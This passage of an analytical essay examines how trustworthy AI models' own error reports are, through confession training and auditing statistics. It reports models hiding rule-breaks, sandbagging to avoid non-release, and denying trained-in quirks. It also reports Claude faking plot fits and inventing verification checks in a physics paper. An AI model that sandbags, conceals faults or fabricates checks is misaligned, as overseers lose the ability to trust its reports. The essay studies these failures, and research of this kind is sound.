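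*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news summary of OpenAI's paper, gives combined results from five tests of hallucination. The figures are shares of all answers:

| | Model admitted a hallucination | Model did not admit one |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contained a hallucination | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Answer contained none | 11% | 42.2% |

The model admitted to 39.2/42.1, or 93%, of its hallucinations (recall), and 39.2/50.2, or 78%, of its admissions were correct (precision). It falsely admitted to a hallucination in about 21% of the answers that had none. The four figures add up to 95.3%, with no explanation in the summary for the remaining 4.7%. If the missing answers were all unadmitted hallucinations, recall would fall to 84%. If they were all false admissions, precision would fall to 71%.

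The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that the model broke a rule and then hid it in 4.4% of cases across OpenAI's stress tests. It does not make clear whether this is a share of all answers or only of those that broke a rule. On the hallucination tests, for example, missed faults made up 2.9% of all answers but 6.9% of those that broke a rule. When the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of the 12 evaluations and less than half the time in the other.

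Barak and colleagues, who all worked on the original paper, published a follow-up in January 2026 with results from a newer and somewhat better training run. Training made the model more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective by misbehaving, where it had previously tended to say it was unsure. An apparent exception was a sandbagging test, in which the model was told that its developers would not release it if it scored above 50%. It often admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit. The follow-up leaves larger-scale tests to future work and does not mention using the method in any released model.

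### Whether the training rewards too many admissions

If developers reward a model for confessing, it might learn to confess to everything. OpenAI responds that it rewards accuracy, so a false admission should lose the reward just as a false denial does. The design does call for this, but a false admission loses the reward only if the judge can recognise it as false.

Suppose the model estimates a probability *p* that its answer contains a certain fault. As before, the judge accepts a true admission with probability *q* and a false denial with probability *h*. Let *d* be the probability that it accepts a true denial and *f* the probability that it accepts a false admission. Admitting the fault earns *pq* + (1 − *p*)*f* on average, and denying it earns *ph* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Admission therefore pays when

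*p*(*q* − *h*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *f*)

A perfect judge accepts all true admissions and denials (*q* = *d* = 1) and no false ones (*f* = *h* = 0), so the model should admit a fault only if it is more likely than not. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts 95% of true admissions (*q*), 80% of false admissions (*f*), 90% of true denials (*d*) and 50% of false denials (*h*). The model then does best by admitting any fault with a probability above 0.1/0.55, or about 18%. If the judge accepted false admissions more readily than true denials, the model would do best by admitting everything. Both imperfect judges reward the model for admitting faults it probably doesn't have, although the developers intended to reward accuracy.

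Barak and colleagues see an advantage in their judge needing no *ground-truth labels*, meaning answers already known to be right or wrong. Developers can therefore train confessions on almost any task, not only on specially built tests. The lack of labels matters little for the chef's letter, because the evidence is in the letter and the confession shows where to look. But if a model admits that it invented a date, a judge without a reliable source can assess only how plausible the admission sounds. The same is true if a model says that it ran a test twice and ignored the first result, and the judge can't see the log. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes a judge that receives the request, the answer and the confession.

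The model made a false admission about 21% of the answers that contained no hallucinations. That is what one would expect from a judge of this kind, but it doesn't show that training caused the false admissions, because the model may have made as many before. The follow-up offers some evidence that it did. When no misbehaviour had occurred, training changed the confessions little, and most of them denied the misbehaviour or did not mention it both before and after training. That comparison pools all the tests, so it could hide an increase in one of them.

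In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) warn about the same problem in a related method. They write that researchers do not know what a model was "actually thinking", and that training it to report mistakes it did not make would teach it spurious correlations instead of honest reporting. They trained a small set of extra weights, switched on after the model has answered, so that a separate "honest persona" can review the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training reviews after seeing how the model had responded to the same task under neutral instructions and under instructions that encouraged misconduct. Comparing the two gave it better grounds for calling a response faulty than the response alone would have.

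They tested the method on the same kind of organism as Cooney and colleagues, a Llama model that exploits reward-model biases and denies doing so. Half of the responses under review showed one of the biases and half were clean:

| Reviewer | Biased responses flagged | Clean responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The organism without the extra training | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 1.7% |
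| Best version of the honest persona | 96.6% | 4.7% |
| Version with the extra weights off while reading the response, trained on the organism's own answers | 96.6% | 22.0% |

The last two versions caught the same share of biased responses, but one made nearly five times as many false admissions as the other. Reporting only the share of faults caught would have hidden this difference. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of several review prompts, so a repeat might give somewhat different figures.

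The honest persona's written reviews often named the bias involved. In one, it said it had mentioned country populations because its reward model favoured them. An outside reader or an ordinary Llama could hardly have guessed this, because the biases are fictional and exist only in the organism's training. But the persona could write a correct review without drawing on any memory of writing the response. It knows the biases from training, so it could reread the response and recognise one of them.

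### What an admission or a denial is worth

An auditor can weigh an admission by comparing how often models with the fault make it and how often models without the fault do:

odds of a fault after the admission = odds before × P(admission | fault) / P(admission | no fault)

Ordinary Llama and the organism with a real hidden objective both said that they had a hidden objective, so the ratio of their confession rates was 1 and the answer didn't help the auditor tell them apart. In Prasanna and colleagues' study, students that had learned the emotional-attachment quirk confessed to it 100% of the time, against 16.5% for the control, a ratio of about 6. For the 12 quirks that the control almost never mentioned, the students' rates averaged about 59%, a ratio of roughly 40. If one model in a hundred had the quirk, a confession would raise the probability that a given model had it from 1% to about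 6% with a ratio of 6, or about 28% with a ratio of 40. Even a specific confession would then probably be false, but it would be a good reason to look for the behaviour itself.

These ratios apply only to the models and prompts that produced them. An auditor can estimate another model's rate of false admissions by including questions about faults the model is known not to have. If it admits to those, its other admissions are weak evidence. Repeating the questions in fresh sessions also helps, because invented goals tend to vary between answers, although some recur.

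How much evidence a denial provides depends on how the developers trained the model. Under a prompt that mentioned no goal, Prasanna and colleagues' teachers confessed to their real quirks only about 4% of the time, so a denial from one of them is almost no evidence that it has no quirk. A model may also deny a fault because it has no knowledge of it. A second set of organisms, trained to deny their quirks by a different method, confessed only 0.3% of the time even under the forceful prompt. A tool that turns a model's activations into text found the quirk much less often in these organisms than in the first set. Prasanna and colleagues think the training damaged the organisms' knowledge of their own quirks, but they can't rule out that it only made them better at concealment.

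Lie detectors don't yet resolve this doubt. Cooney and colleagues tested four on organisms whose written reasoning showed that they knew what they were denying. Two established detectors, which use a model's activations or its word probabilities, scored 0.50 and 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and a new one scored 0.65. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had chosen the organisms based on that reasoning.

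The absence of a confession is more informative if the model has had confession training and the fault is of a kind it can recognise. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers contain a hallucination and that OpenAI's rates carry over from its tests, which were designed to provoke hallucinations. Only about 0.5% of the answers without an admission would then contain a hallucination. But only about 19% of admissions would be correct, because false admissions from the many sound answers would outnumber true admissions from the few faulty ones. An auditor could use such confessions to decide which answers to check first, but not to count errors. Confessions also cover only the objectives they list. Barak and colleagues caution that a model might confess honestly to what people ask about and still not reveal a fault that nobody thought to ask about.

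## Effects on scientific writing

An auditor who doubts a model's account of its mistakes can question the model again, but someone reading a scientific paper usually can't. If a model wrote the limitations section, a correction notice or a description of what failed, most readers have only the text to go on. Other scientists may still rely on it when deciding which methods to try.

### A physics paper written with Claude

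In December 2025, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 as it worked through a particle physics calculation and wrote it up. His account, *vibe physics*, appeared as a guest post on Anthropic's website on 23 March 2026. Anthropic makes Claude and had an interest in publishing a success story. Schwartz is also enthusiastic about the result, so he had little reason to exaggerate Claude's failures, but most of the details come only from his account.

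The calculation concerns the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. The *C-parameter*, a number between 0 and 1, describes the shape of this debris. Three outgoing particles can produce a value of at most 3/4, and higher values require a fourth particle. The usual approximations break down near 3/4, and the calculation was meant to correct the prediction there. The correction depends on a *factorization formula*, which splits the prediction into separate parts for the original collision, the narrow jets of particles it produces, and the low-energy or "soft" radiation around them.

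Schwartz gave Claude only written instructions. He did not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, although he allowed himself to pass on work by GPT and Gemini. The three models drafted a plan, which Claude divided into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude saved the result of each task in a file and read its earlier summaries before starting the next. Over two weeks the paper went through more than 110 drafts.

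By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 tasks and a professional-looking 20-page draft. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the underlying errors. For a later plot, he had asked for a band showing the prediction's uncertainty from three sources, but Claude decided that one was too large and dropped it, then smoothed the curve. Schwartz writes that Claude faked results in the hope that he wouldn't notice, though the project's files could confirm only the changes and not the motive.

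Claude also invented checks. When Schwartz asked it to verify that its formulas agreed with simpler, known approximations, it kept writing "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. An invented check makes work look better than it is, unlike an invented error, which makes it look worse. Readers need the same evidence to detect either one, because both fluently describe something that didn't happen.

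After several days of corrections, Schwartz asked Claude to look for more errors, and it found none. Its recall was zero, because the factorization formula, on which all the later results depended, was wrong. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz had also missed the problem at first, and needed hours to confirm it. When he told Claude to derive a new jet function from first principles, it corrected the formula and recalculated what followed from it.

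### What supported Claude's admissions

Claude admitted faults readily when Schwartz challenged it. Five of its admissions appear below, with the evidence for each apart from Claude's own statement.

| What Claude admitted | Evidence beyond Claude's word |
|---|---|
| The first stage had 14 tasks, not the 7 it had finished | The plan lists the tasks, so anyone can count them |
| A formula in the draft was incorrect | Claude was comparing the draft with its own notes. A mismatch shows that they differ, not which is wrong, and Schwartz doesn't identify the formula |
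| It had been "masking the problem" with a term containing ln 3 | Schwartz reports finding many adjusted parameters, but gives no details of this one |
| A verification document contained terms that were not in the paper | Schwartz says the same, and comparing the two documents would settle it |
| It had "cheated" by using a formula that multiplies a known result by a correction factor | The algebra is right: when the factor is 1, the formula returns the known result, so it passes that test automatically. Only the code can show that Claude used it |

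There is no sign that Claude invented any of these five faults. But most of the admissions came after an expert who was usually right objected, and a model that agreed with every objection would have made the same admissions. To tell whether Claude recognized its faults or simply agreed, someone would have to object to correct passages. Schwartz had no reason to try that, although he does say that when he pressed Claude long enough, it gave the answer he seemed to want even if it wasn't justified.

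In a sixth admission, Claude described its error in a misleading way. It wrote that two lines of the draft merely asserted that soft radiation raises the C-parameter in proportion to its energy, and that the true increase was "quadratic in the out-of-plane direction, not linear!" Schwartz has posted a draft dated 22 December, *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder in e+e− Annihilation* (2025), which gives the increase as

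δC = (3/2) × (ω/*Q*) × *k̂*²

Here ω is the energy of the soft radiation, *Q* is the total energy of the collision, and *k̂* is the part of the radiation's direction that points out of the plane of the three jets. The increase is proportional to ω and to the square of *k̂*. The final paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), has an equivalent formula. The two lines, as Claude described them, therefore had the right dependence on energy but left out the direction. Claude was right that something was missing, but a reader could easily take "not linear" to mean that the dependence on energy was wrong.

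The December draft also contains a claimed check that the final paper casts doubt on. According to the draft's summary of results, a direct calculation of a quantity called the soft anomalous dimension gave 12*C*<sub>F</sub> + 2β<sub>0</sub>, the value that the factorization formula required. The draft presents this agreement as "a nontrivial check of the factorization formula". But by Schwartz's account, the formula was still wrong at that point. The final paper has the new jet functions he describes and gives the quantity as 2(2*C*<sub>F</sub> + *C*<sub>A</sub>) ln 3.

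The two versions may define the quantity differently, so the change alone doesn't prove that the first value was wrong. But β<sub>0</sub> depends on the number of quark types, and it is hard to see how that number could have come out of this calculation, which involves the emission of a single gluon. Claude may have started from the value it needed and written a derivation that led there, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the cosine. One of the verification documents that Claude later disowned described coefficients in an Appendix B as "constructed to satisfy" a consistency condition, so finding that they satisfy it doesn't verify them.

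These comparisons are possible only because Schwartz kept and published an early draft. Anthropic has also put some of Claude's task files online, including *Task 1.1*, a review of an earlier paper on the same kind of boundary. Like any transcript, those files show what Claude wrote, but they don't prove that it did the calculations.

### Looking for an invented "mistakes" section

There seems to be no published case, with a record outsiders can check, of an AI-drafted paper, post or retrospective that clearly listed mistakes that never happened. This absence is weak evidence of how common such cases are, because one would come to light only if someone compared the list with a record and published the result, and few people have a reason to. The claims below about scientific papers are therefore inferred from related cases.

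A related case comes from the site of Victor Queiroz, a programmer, where an AI agent called Cael writes posts. One post under Cael's name claimed that the agent had written mostly about what went wrong "in twelve days of existence". *Errata* (Cael, 2026) pointed out that the post's date and Cael's stated birthdate were only one day apart, which confirms that the error was real. The erratum first says that the source of the number is unknown, then suggests that Cael wrote a plausible figure without checking it. That may be right, but nobody tested it. A later post, *What They Got Wrong About Me*, says that other models wrote both the original post and the erratum under Cael's name while Queiroz was over his usage limit. The first-person explanation may therefore come from a model that did not make the error.

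*The Model-Generation Audit*, by the blogger ashitaorbis, may contain an invented error. It describes how three AI models checked 33 posts that the blogger had written with Claude Code. It includes two accounts of one technical error, the claim that a language-processing model uses a function called ReLU when it uses one called GELU. According to one passage, an AI agent sent to correct the post introduced ReLU. According to another, ReLU was the original error, and the agent replaced it with a different wrong detail. Unless there were two rounds of correction, at least one of these accounts is wrong. The blogger writes every post with Claude Code, presumably including the audit. Earlier versions of the post about the language-processing model would show what happened.

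In other cases, someone caught the false claim before publication. According to Huber, Claude's false report of a prompt injection nearly went into a public request to merge code. In *AI Drafted My Article. It Invented a Number About Me*, Fukuda describes finding a made-up 40% statistic about himself in a draft by Claude. Of the two, only Huber's example comes close to an invented failure in the work itself.

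### Limitations that fit almost any study

A writer can fill a limitations section without knowing much about the study, because most samples could be larger and most results might not hold elsewhere. *BAGELS* (Al Azher, Mokarrama et al., 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that human authors who have to discuss limitations sometimes offer generic or irrelevant ones. "Lessons learned" sections also have stock contents, such as a data bug that distorted the first results or a test the team should have run earlier.

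Stock limitations are often true because they describe study designs, and many studies have similar designs. Stock lessons are more likely to be false because they describe particular events. Suppose 70% of studies in a field have small samples and 5% had a bug that distorted the first results. If a model put both claims in every paper without checking the study, it would be right about the sample 70% of the time and about the bug 5% of the time, though the claims would sound equally reasonable.

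Al Azher and colleagues tested how well models can write limitations for papers on language processing, machine learning and biology. They removed each paper's own limitations section, gave a model the rest or a part of it, and compared the model's list with what the authors had written. For some papers they also collected the weaknesses that peer reviewers had pointed out. The results for GPT-4o mini were:

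| Text the model received | Authors' limitations that the model covered | Model's items matching the authors' | Model's items matching reviewers' comments | Model's items matching either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, introduction and conclusion | 57.65% | 19.76% | 56.79% | 76.27% |
| Full paper | 61.55% | 40.04% | 56.77% | 42.59% |

The model covered more than half of the limitations the authors had listed without being given the methods or results sections, and adding those sections raised its coverage by only about four percentage points. Reliance on stock limitations would explain this, and Al Azher and colleagues name "small sample size" and "generalizability" as generic items that a model may favour. But the three short sections it was given do contain information, and the researchers chose them because they resembled limitations sections more closely than other parts of the papers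 did.

Comparing an item with the authors' list doesn't establish whether the item is true. Authors leave things out, and many of the unmatched items resembled a reviewer's comment, so an unmatched item isn't necessarily false. GPT-4o mini counted two items as a match if it considered them similar in content or topic, so a vague remark about the data could match a specific complaint about it. Three graduate students who checked 200 pairs largely agreed with GPT-4o mini, but they were also judging similarity.

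Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. When the input was the full paper, fewer items matched the combined list than matched the reviewers' comments alone, although adding to a reference list shouldn't reduce the matches. Two tables give the same figures for the short input and the authors' limitations, though one is labelled as covering language-processing papers and the other machine-learning papers. So the percentages are best treated as rough. They come from an old, small model and cover limitations rather than past mistakes. A similar test of "lessons learned" sections would need project logs for comparison, which published papers rarely include.

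### Accounts of failed research by AI

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes what went wrong when language models carried out four whole research projects in machine learning. Six modules running Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the research, while Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Three of the projects failed. The fourth produced a paper on why one method did not work for detecting *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

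That paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science, an experimental conference held online in October 2025 that required an AI system as first author. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) explains that authors also had to disclose publicly how they had used AI. An expert quoted by Scimex adds that they had to report limitations they encountered when using it.

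The conference's checklist had a scale for AI's role at each stage of a project, from A (at least 95% human work) to D (at least 95% AI work). Trehan and Chopra gave their paper a C (50% to 95% AI) for developing the hypothesis and a D for designing the experiments, running them and writing the paper. They wrote that humans only supplied access tokens when the experiments were run, and only did a final "sanity check" and minor copy-editing on the writing.

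The checklist entries seem to understate how much people did to correct the system's errors. Elsewhere in their report, Trehan and Chopra say that the system failed to flag degenerate output in the accepted project until a person intervened. They also describe two rounds of editing with Claude Code, the second to tone down overoptimistic claims. The conference audited the paper's code, but that would not reveal who had noticed the degenerate output.

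From the four projects, Trehan and Chopra compiled a list of six recurring failures. The models fell back on familiar tools from their training data, drifted from the planned method and lost track of earlier decisions. They also claimed success too early, lacked specialist knowledge and designed poor experiments. Because people compiled the list, it is less exposed to the problems of a model describing itself. However, they based it on observation rather than counts, and they acknowledge that four projects are too few to show how common each failure is.

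Claude Code wrote part of the project's record. At the end of each session, it logged the work completed, the decisions made and the files changed, but its instructions did not ask for failed attempts. A model that later wrote a history of the project from these logs would therefore have gaps to fill where the failures should be. Trehan and Chopra found a similar problem with reports of success. Models announced good results despite obvious failures because they read summary reports from the experiments instead of the raw logs. Trehan and Chopra suspect that training on human ratings caused this optimism, but they did not test that.

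### How a false account does damage

A false report of failure can turn researchers away from a sound method. One of the failed projects was meant to combine a learned model of an environment with a planner that searches through possible actions. Training ran into computing limits after only 1% of its steps, and Claude Code proposed replacing the planned method with a simpler one. According to Trehan and Chopra, Claude Code often treated a long running time as an error to fix. If a retrospective had then listed the planner as a failed method, the claim would have been unsupported, because nobody had finished testing it.

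Readers who don't know that some reported failures are invented can give up on a method far too readily. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of working, and that a proper trial fails 20% of the time if the method works and 90% of the time if it doesn't. After one reported failure, the chance that the method works falls to about 18%. But if half of all write-ups report a failure no matter what happened, the same report should lower the chance only to about 39%. These numbers are made up, but the direction of the mistake does not depend on them.

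An invented error can also lead someone to "correct" a paper that was right. If Karagila had been less sure of his proof, for example, he might have rewritten a sound step in response to ChatGPT's output. The risk grows as more authors use AI checkers. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), one such checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per published AI paper.

Corrections can add errors even when the original complaint is fair. In the first round of the audit of 33 posts, ashitaorbis had twenty AI agents fix 85 serious errors that reviewing models had found. One agent corrected a citation but added the false claim that the cited cost savings came from production use, when they came from a benchmark study. Another corrected a misleading account of a proposal by the investor Warren Buffett but added a clause to his quotation that he hadn't written. A second review found about 137 more serious errors,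 although most had been there from the start. AI models found, ranked and fixed the errors, so some of the supposed errors may also have been invented. This is one blogger's account, but scientific corrections would be open to the same problem. Readers may also be less likely to question a correction notice than the original text, because they assume that someone has just checked it.

Studies of AI failure would include false data if they accepted models' accounts of their own errors without checking them. A researcher might collect 200 reported mistakes, of which 120 are real and 80 invented. If 30 of the real ones and 60 of the invented ones involve data handling, that category makes up 45% of the reports but only 25% of the real mistakes. The researcher would conclude that data handling is the main problem, and developers might focus on fixing it. Collecting more reports would not help,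 because the same models would keep inventing the same typical mistakes.

AI-written retrospectives could also end up in training data. Trehan and Chopra point out that models have few examples of failed attempts to learn from because scientists rarely record them, and propose collecting data from experts working with models. AI-written retrospectives would be an easy way to fill that gap, but if they contained invented failures, future models would learn a false picture of what failures look like.

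### What disclosure rules cover

Publishers mostly regulate who counts as an author and who is responsible. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that Springer Nature, *Science* and two major style guides do not allow AI tools to be authors, and that most journals ask authors to declare their use of AI. Most publishers also hold authors fully responsible for their manuscripts' accuracy. Journals rely mainly on authors to certify that they followed these rules. arXiv, the preprint server where Schwartz posted his paper, uses moderators and automated screening to flag suspicious submissions.

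The December draft of the physics paper listed Claude Opus 4.5 as second author. The final version calls it an "AI research assistant". Schwartz explained in March 2026 that arXiv forbids AI co-authors because they can't take responsibility. He agreed with that reasoning and stated in the acknowledgements that he was fully responsible for the paper's content.

None of these rules specifically covers the accuracy of a model's account of its own errors. The general duty of accuracy still applies to a "lessons learned" section, so an author who publishes an invented mistake is responsible for it. But readers can't tell from a declaration of AI use in preparing the manuscript whether anyone checked that section against the project's logs. Individual journals may have additional requirements.

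Even a prominent and well-meant disclosure can be incomplete. The abstract of the physics paper credits Claude with all the calculations. In his account on Anthropic's site, Schwartz says that GPT eventually solved the integral for the soft function, one of the core ingredients, and that Claude then incorporated the solution. A physicist could check the integral without knowing which model solved it, but anyone using the paper as evidence of what Claude can do would need that information.

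## How to obtain an account of errors that can be checked

Unlike most readers of a paper, the person who runs the model can check its account of errors, but only if they set up software to keep a record beforehand, because a record that was never kept can't be recovered later.

### Asking for entries that someone can look up

The software that carries out the model's tool calls should log each request with its full result, including runs that failed or printed nothing, and keep every version of every file. The model should not be able to edit these records. Its own notes are a poor substitute because they may leave out failed attempts.

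The request should leave open whether there are any errors. For example, the user could write, "Compare this draft with the log and the source files. List any errors you find, or write 'none found'." For each error, the user can ask for its location, the text before and after the correction, and the log entry or test that shows it. The request should also let the model write "no evidence" in any of these fields, because a required field can lead it to invent an answer, just as asking for a set number of errors can.

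A model can invent these details too, even after confession training, but a specific detail can be checked. A person or an ordinary program should check it against the log itself, not the model's quotation from the log. Sometimes a text search is enough, as it was for Huber's false security incident. The checker can then mark each entry as confirmed, contradicted or, if the log doesn't cover it, unsupported.

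Causes need a separate field. A cause remains a hypothesis until someone changes the supposed cause and sees whether the error goes away.

### Two entries from a constructed log

Suppose the log of the bus report covers the whole session, and only these entries concern fares or the yearly total:

| Log entry | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Open the fare spreadsheet and list its column headings | Route, ticket type, fare |
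| 31 | Run a program that adds up passengers for every month except month 3 | 1,146,000 |
| 32 | Save draft 1 | Gives the yearly total as 1,146,000 |
| 58 | Save draft 2 | Gives the same total |

Asked for errors in the form described above, the model reports two:

| Field | First reported error | Second reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Used the mean fare instead of the median | Left March out of the yearly total |
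| Location | Draft 1, section on fares | Draft 2, first paragraph |
| Text before | "The mean fare was $2.40" | "1,146,000 passengers" |
| Text after | "The median fare was $2.10" | None until the missing data arrive |
| Evidence | Log entry 12 | Log entry 31 |
| Suspected cause | Chose the wrong kind of average | The source file was incomplete |

The error in the first item is invented. The item cites log entry 12, which exists but shows only column headings. No program in the log computed a fare, and a search of draft 1 for "fare" finds nothing. The quoted sentence made this easy to check, because it would be in draft 1 if the report were true.

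The second error is real. The source file has 98,000 passengers for March, and its twelve months add up to 1,244,000. The file is therefore complete, so the suspected cause is wrong. When the user removes the exclusion of month 3 and runs the program again, the program returns 1,244,000, which confirms that the exclusion caused the error. The corrected account should also record that draft 2 still contains the wrong total.

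If the model's stated reason for excluding March is that the figures looked like duplicates, the user can record that reason as a hypothesis. Testing this hypothesis would take several runs of the original task, some with figures that look duplicated and some without.

### Using a control text

Checking every entry takes time, and a user may first want to know how often a model reports errors that aren't there. One way to find out is to give it a *control text*, a similar piece of work that contains no errors, with exactly the same request. If the model reports three errors in the control and five in the draft, then

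real errors among the five ≈ 5 − 3 = 2

This comparison doesn't show which two are real. It also works only if the control has no errors. If one of the three reports about the control was correct, the model made only two false reports there, and the estimate for the draft rises to three. A short text that someone has verified line by line is a safer control than a published paper. The GPT-5 checker in *To Err Is Human* flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 AI papers, and most of the flags that people checked were right.

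The control must also resemble the draft in length, subject and difficulty, since a longer or more technical text gives a model more to misread. And the number of false reports must not depend on how many real errors the text contains. A model that tends to list five errors in any text breaks this assumption. It would report five in the control and five in a draft with five real errors, and the subtraction would give zero.

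If false reports occur at random, finding three in a single control is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8. Running several controls would narrow that range, but the number of false reports would still vary from draft to draft.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) shows why a control is worth the effort. It gave three open models the full texts of articles from eight journals and asked about "clear errors". All three reported them in most of the articles. Gemma 3 27B did so for almost all of the articles, and GPT-OSS 120B for more than 90% in six of the journals. The rate depended much more on the model than on the journal. Some of the articles surely had errors, but when a model reports errors in nearly every article, its answer is little evidence about any particular one.

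### Using planted errors

A control text measures false reports. To estimate how many real errors a model misses, a user can plant known errors in a copy of the draft and see how many of them it finds. Suppose that it finds 7 of 10 planted errors and that it also reports 14 others, which the user has confirmed. If it finds the draft's own errors at the same rate, then

other errors in the draft ≈ 14 / (7/10) = 20

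and about six remain unfound. Only confirmed errors belong in the 14. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes a program for checking manuscripts, shows what can happen otherwise. The program found 67 of 68 planted errors, all of them fake citation commands or broken cross-references. But when Claude Sonnet judged 379 of its top findings on real papers, it rated only 14% as true, 60% as false and the rest as uncertain. Claude Sonnet may have misjudged some of them, but high recall on planted errors clearly does not guarantee high precision.

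The estimate depends most on the assumption that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Using a single detection rate can also make the estimate wrong if some kinds of error are harder to find than others. Suppose the model found all six planted wrong numbers but only one of four planted omissions, and that the 14 other errors it found were eight wrong numbers and six omissions. Estimating the two kinds separately gives 8/1 + 6/0.25 = 32 errors instead of 20.

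*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) considers this kind of scaling for psychology papers and explains where it fails. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten papers, and every system he tested missed the same seven. All seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that a study had reported all its measures. If a model finds none of the planted errors of some kind, the formula divides by zero and can't estimate how many real errors of that kind there are.

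Ten planted errors are also too few for a precise estimate. Finding 7 of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 35% to 93%, so the estimated total could be anywhere from 15 to 40. Finding 70 of 100 would narrow that range to between 18 and 23. Neither range allows for chance in the count of 14.

The list of known errors can be wrong. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that look for made-up citations, labelled 27 real papers as nonexistent until an audit found the mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of the 27 as made up, and those false alarms would have counted as successes under the original labels. When a user plants errors by hand, a saved comparison of the original and altered versions gives a reliable list.

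### How well models find errors

Most of the evidence on finding errors concerns mistakes in finished scientific papers. It doesn't cover events during the work, such as a failed run, so it only partly applies to a model's account of its own errors.

*To Err Is Human* used one GPT-5 model to look for objective mistakes in papers and a second to try to remove false alarms. The researchers checked 316 reported mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Some false alarms came from faulty text extraction, as when the software lost a square root sign and the checker flagged the resulting formula. Others came from unusual notation that a paper had properly defined. To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

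The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. About 83% of them, or 3.9, would be real, and dividing by the recall of 0.6 gives about 6.5 real mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because the researchers measured precision on papers in which the checker had flagged something potentially serious, and recall on errors that they had written themselves.

The checker's suggested corrections were less reliable than its error reports. It suggested corrections for 207 of 240 confirmed errors, and 157 of those corrections were right. That means it correctly fixed about 65% of the confirmed errors, and about one in four of its suggestions was wrong. A user who confirms an error therefore still has to check the correction in the "text after" field.

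*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower recall for GPT-5. The test set had 713 pairs of a paper and a planted error that undermined one of the paper's main claims. GPT-5 did best of five models, but it located the error in only 39.1% of cases when it could name ten passages and 19.2% when it could name three. The errors were hard by design, because Xi and colleagues discarded any error that the model that wrote it could find again. That step and a related filter removed 93% of the errors GPT-5 wrote. The gap between 60% and 39% for the same model shows that recall depends strongly on which errors people plant.

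Results from 2026 are higher. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of Litvak's 100 errors, and he cites a best result of 71.6% from *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which planted errors in papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments about anything other than the 100 errors were right. Some evidence also comes from natural errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 26 papers in mathematics and computer science with 29 verified errors that had led to corrections or retractions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own found more than half of these errors.

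In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured both missed errors and false reports. They planted 357 errors in recent astrophysics and machine learning preprints, and also gave each system a copy of every paper with no errors planted in it. Because these copies could still contain errors of their own, a panel of models and some mechanical tests judged whether each complaint about them was justified. Most of the twelve systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and the false positives were mainly complaints about mathematics.

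The astrophysics results show how much instructions and tools can matter. The table gives the share of planted errors that four systems found:

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence request for a review | 9.3% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 48.8% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 58.1% | 53.3% |
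| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, same instructions plus tools | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| Skepthical, which always fetches cited papers | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |

Detailed instructions helped Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5, which found about 61% either way. Claude Code did better on numbers because it wrote and ran short programs to check them, much as the user did with the March total. Skepthical, Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, combines models from three companies, so its lead doesn't come only from looking things up. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 scored 81.1% and Skepthical 76.7%, a difference too small to show which is better, and Skepthical's advantage on citations disappeared. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the other models' training had covered that literature better.

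### Errors in a model's own output

The studies above asked models to check other people's papers. A model may do worse on text that appears as its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and recorded how often the model still reached the right answer. He defines the "blind spot" as

1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

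Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, seemingly in large part because the training data rarely showed a model correcting itself. On arithmetic word problems, Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 97%. After brief training on 5,306 examples that contained corrections, it corrected 55.6% of the errors in the user's message and 36.3% of those in its own reply, so its blind spot fell to 35%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%.

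Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, so the headline figure applies to an older kind of model. It also comes from errors that Tsui inserted. When he presented models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This agrees fairly well with Tran's test, in which a fresh chat repaired no persistent errors.

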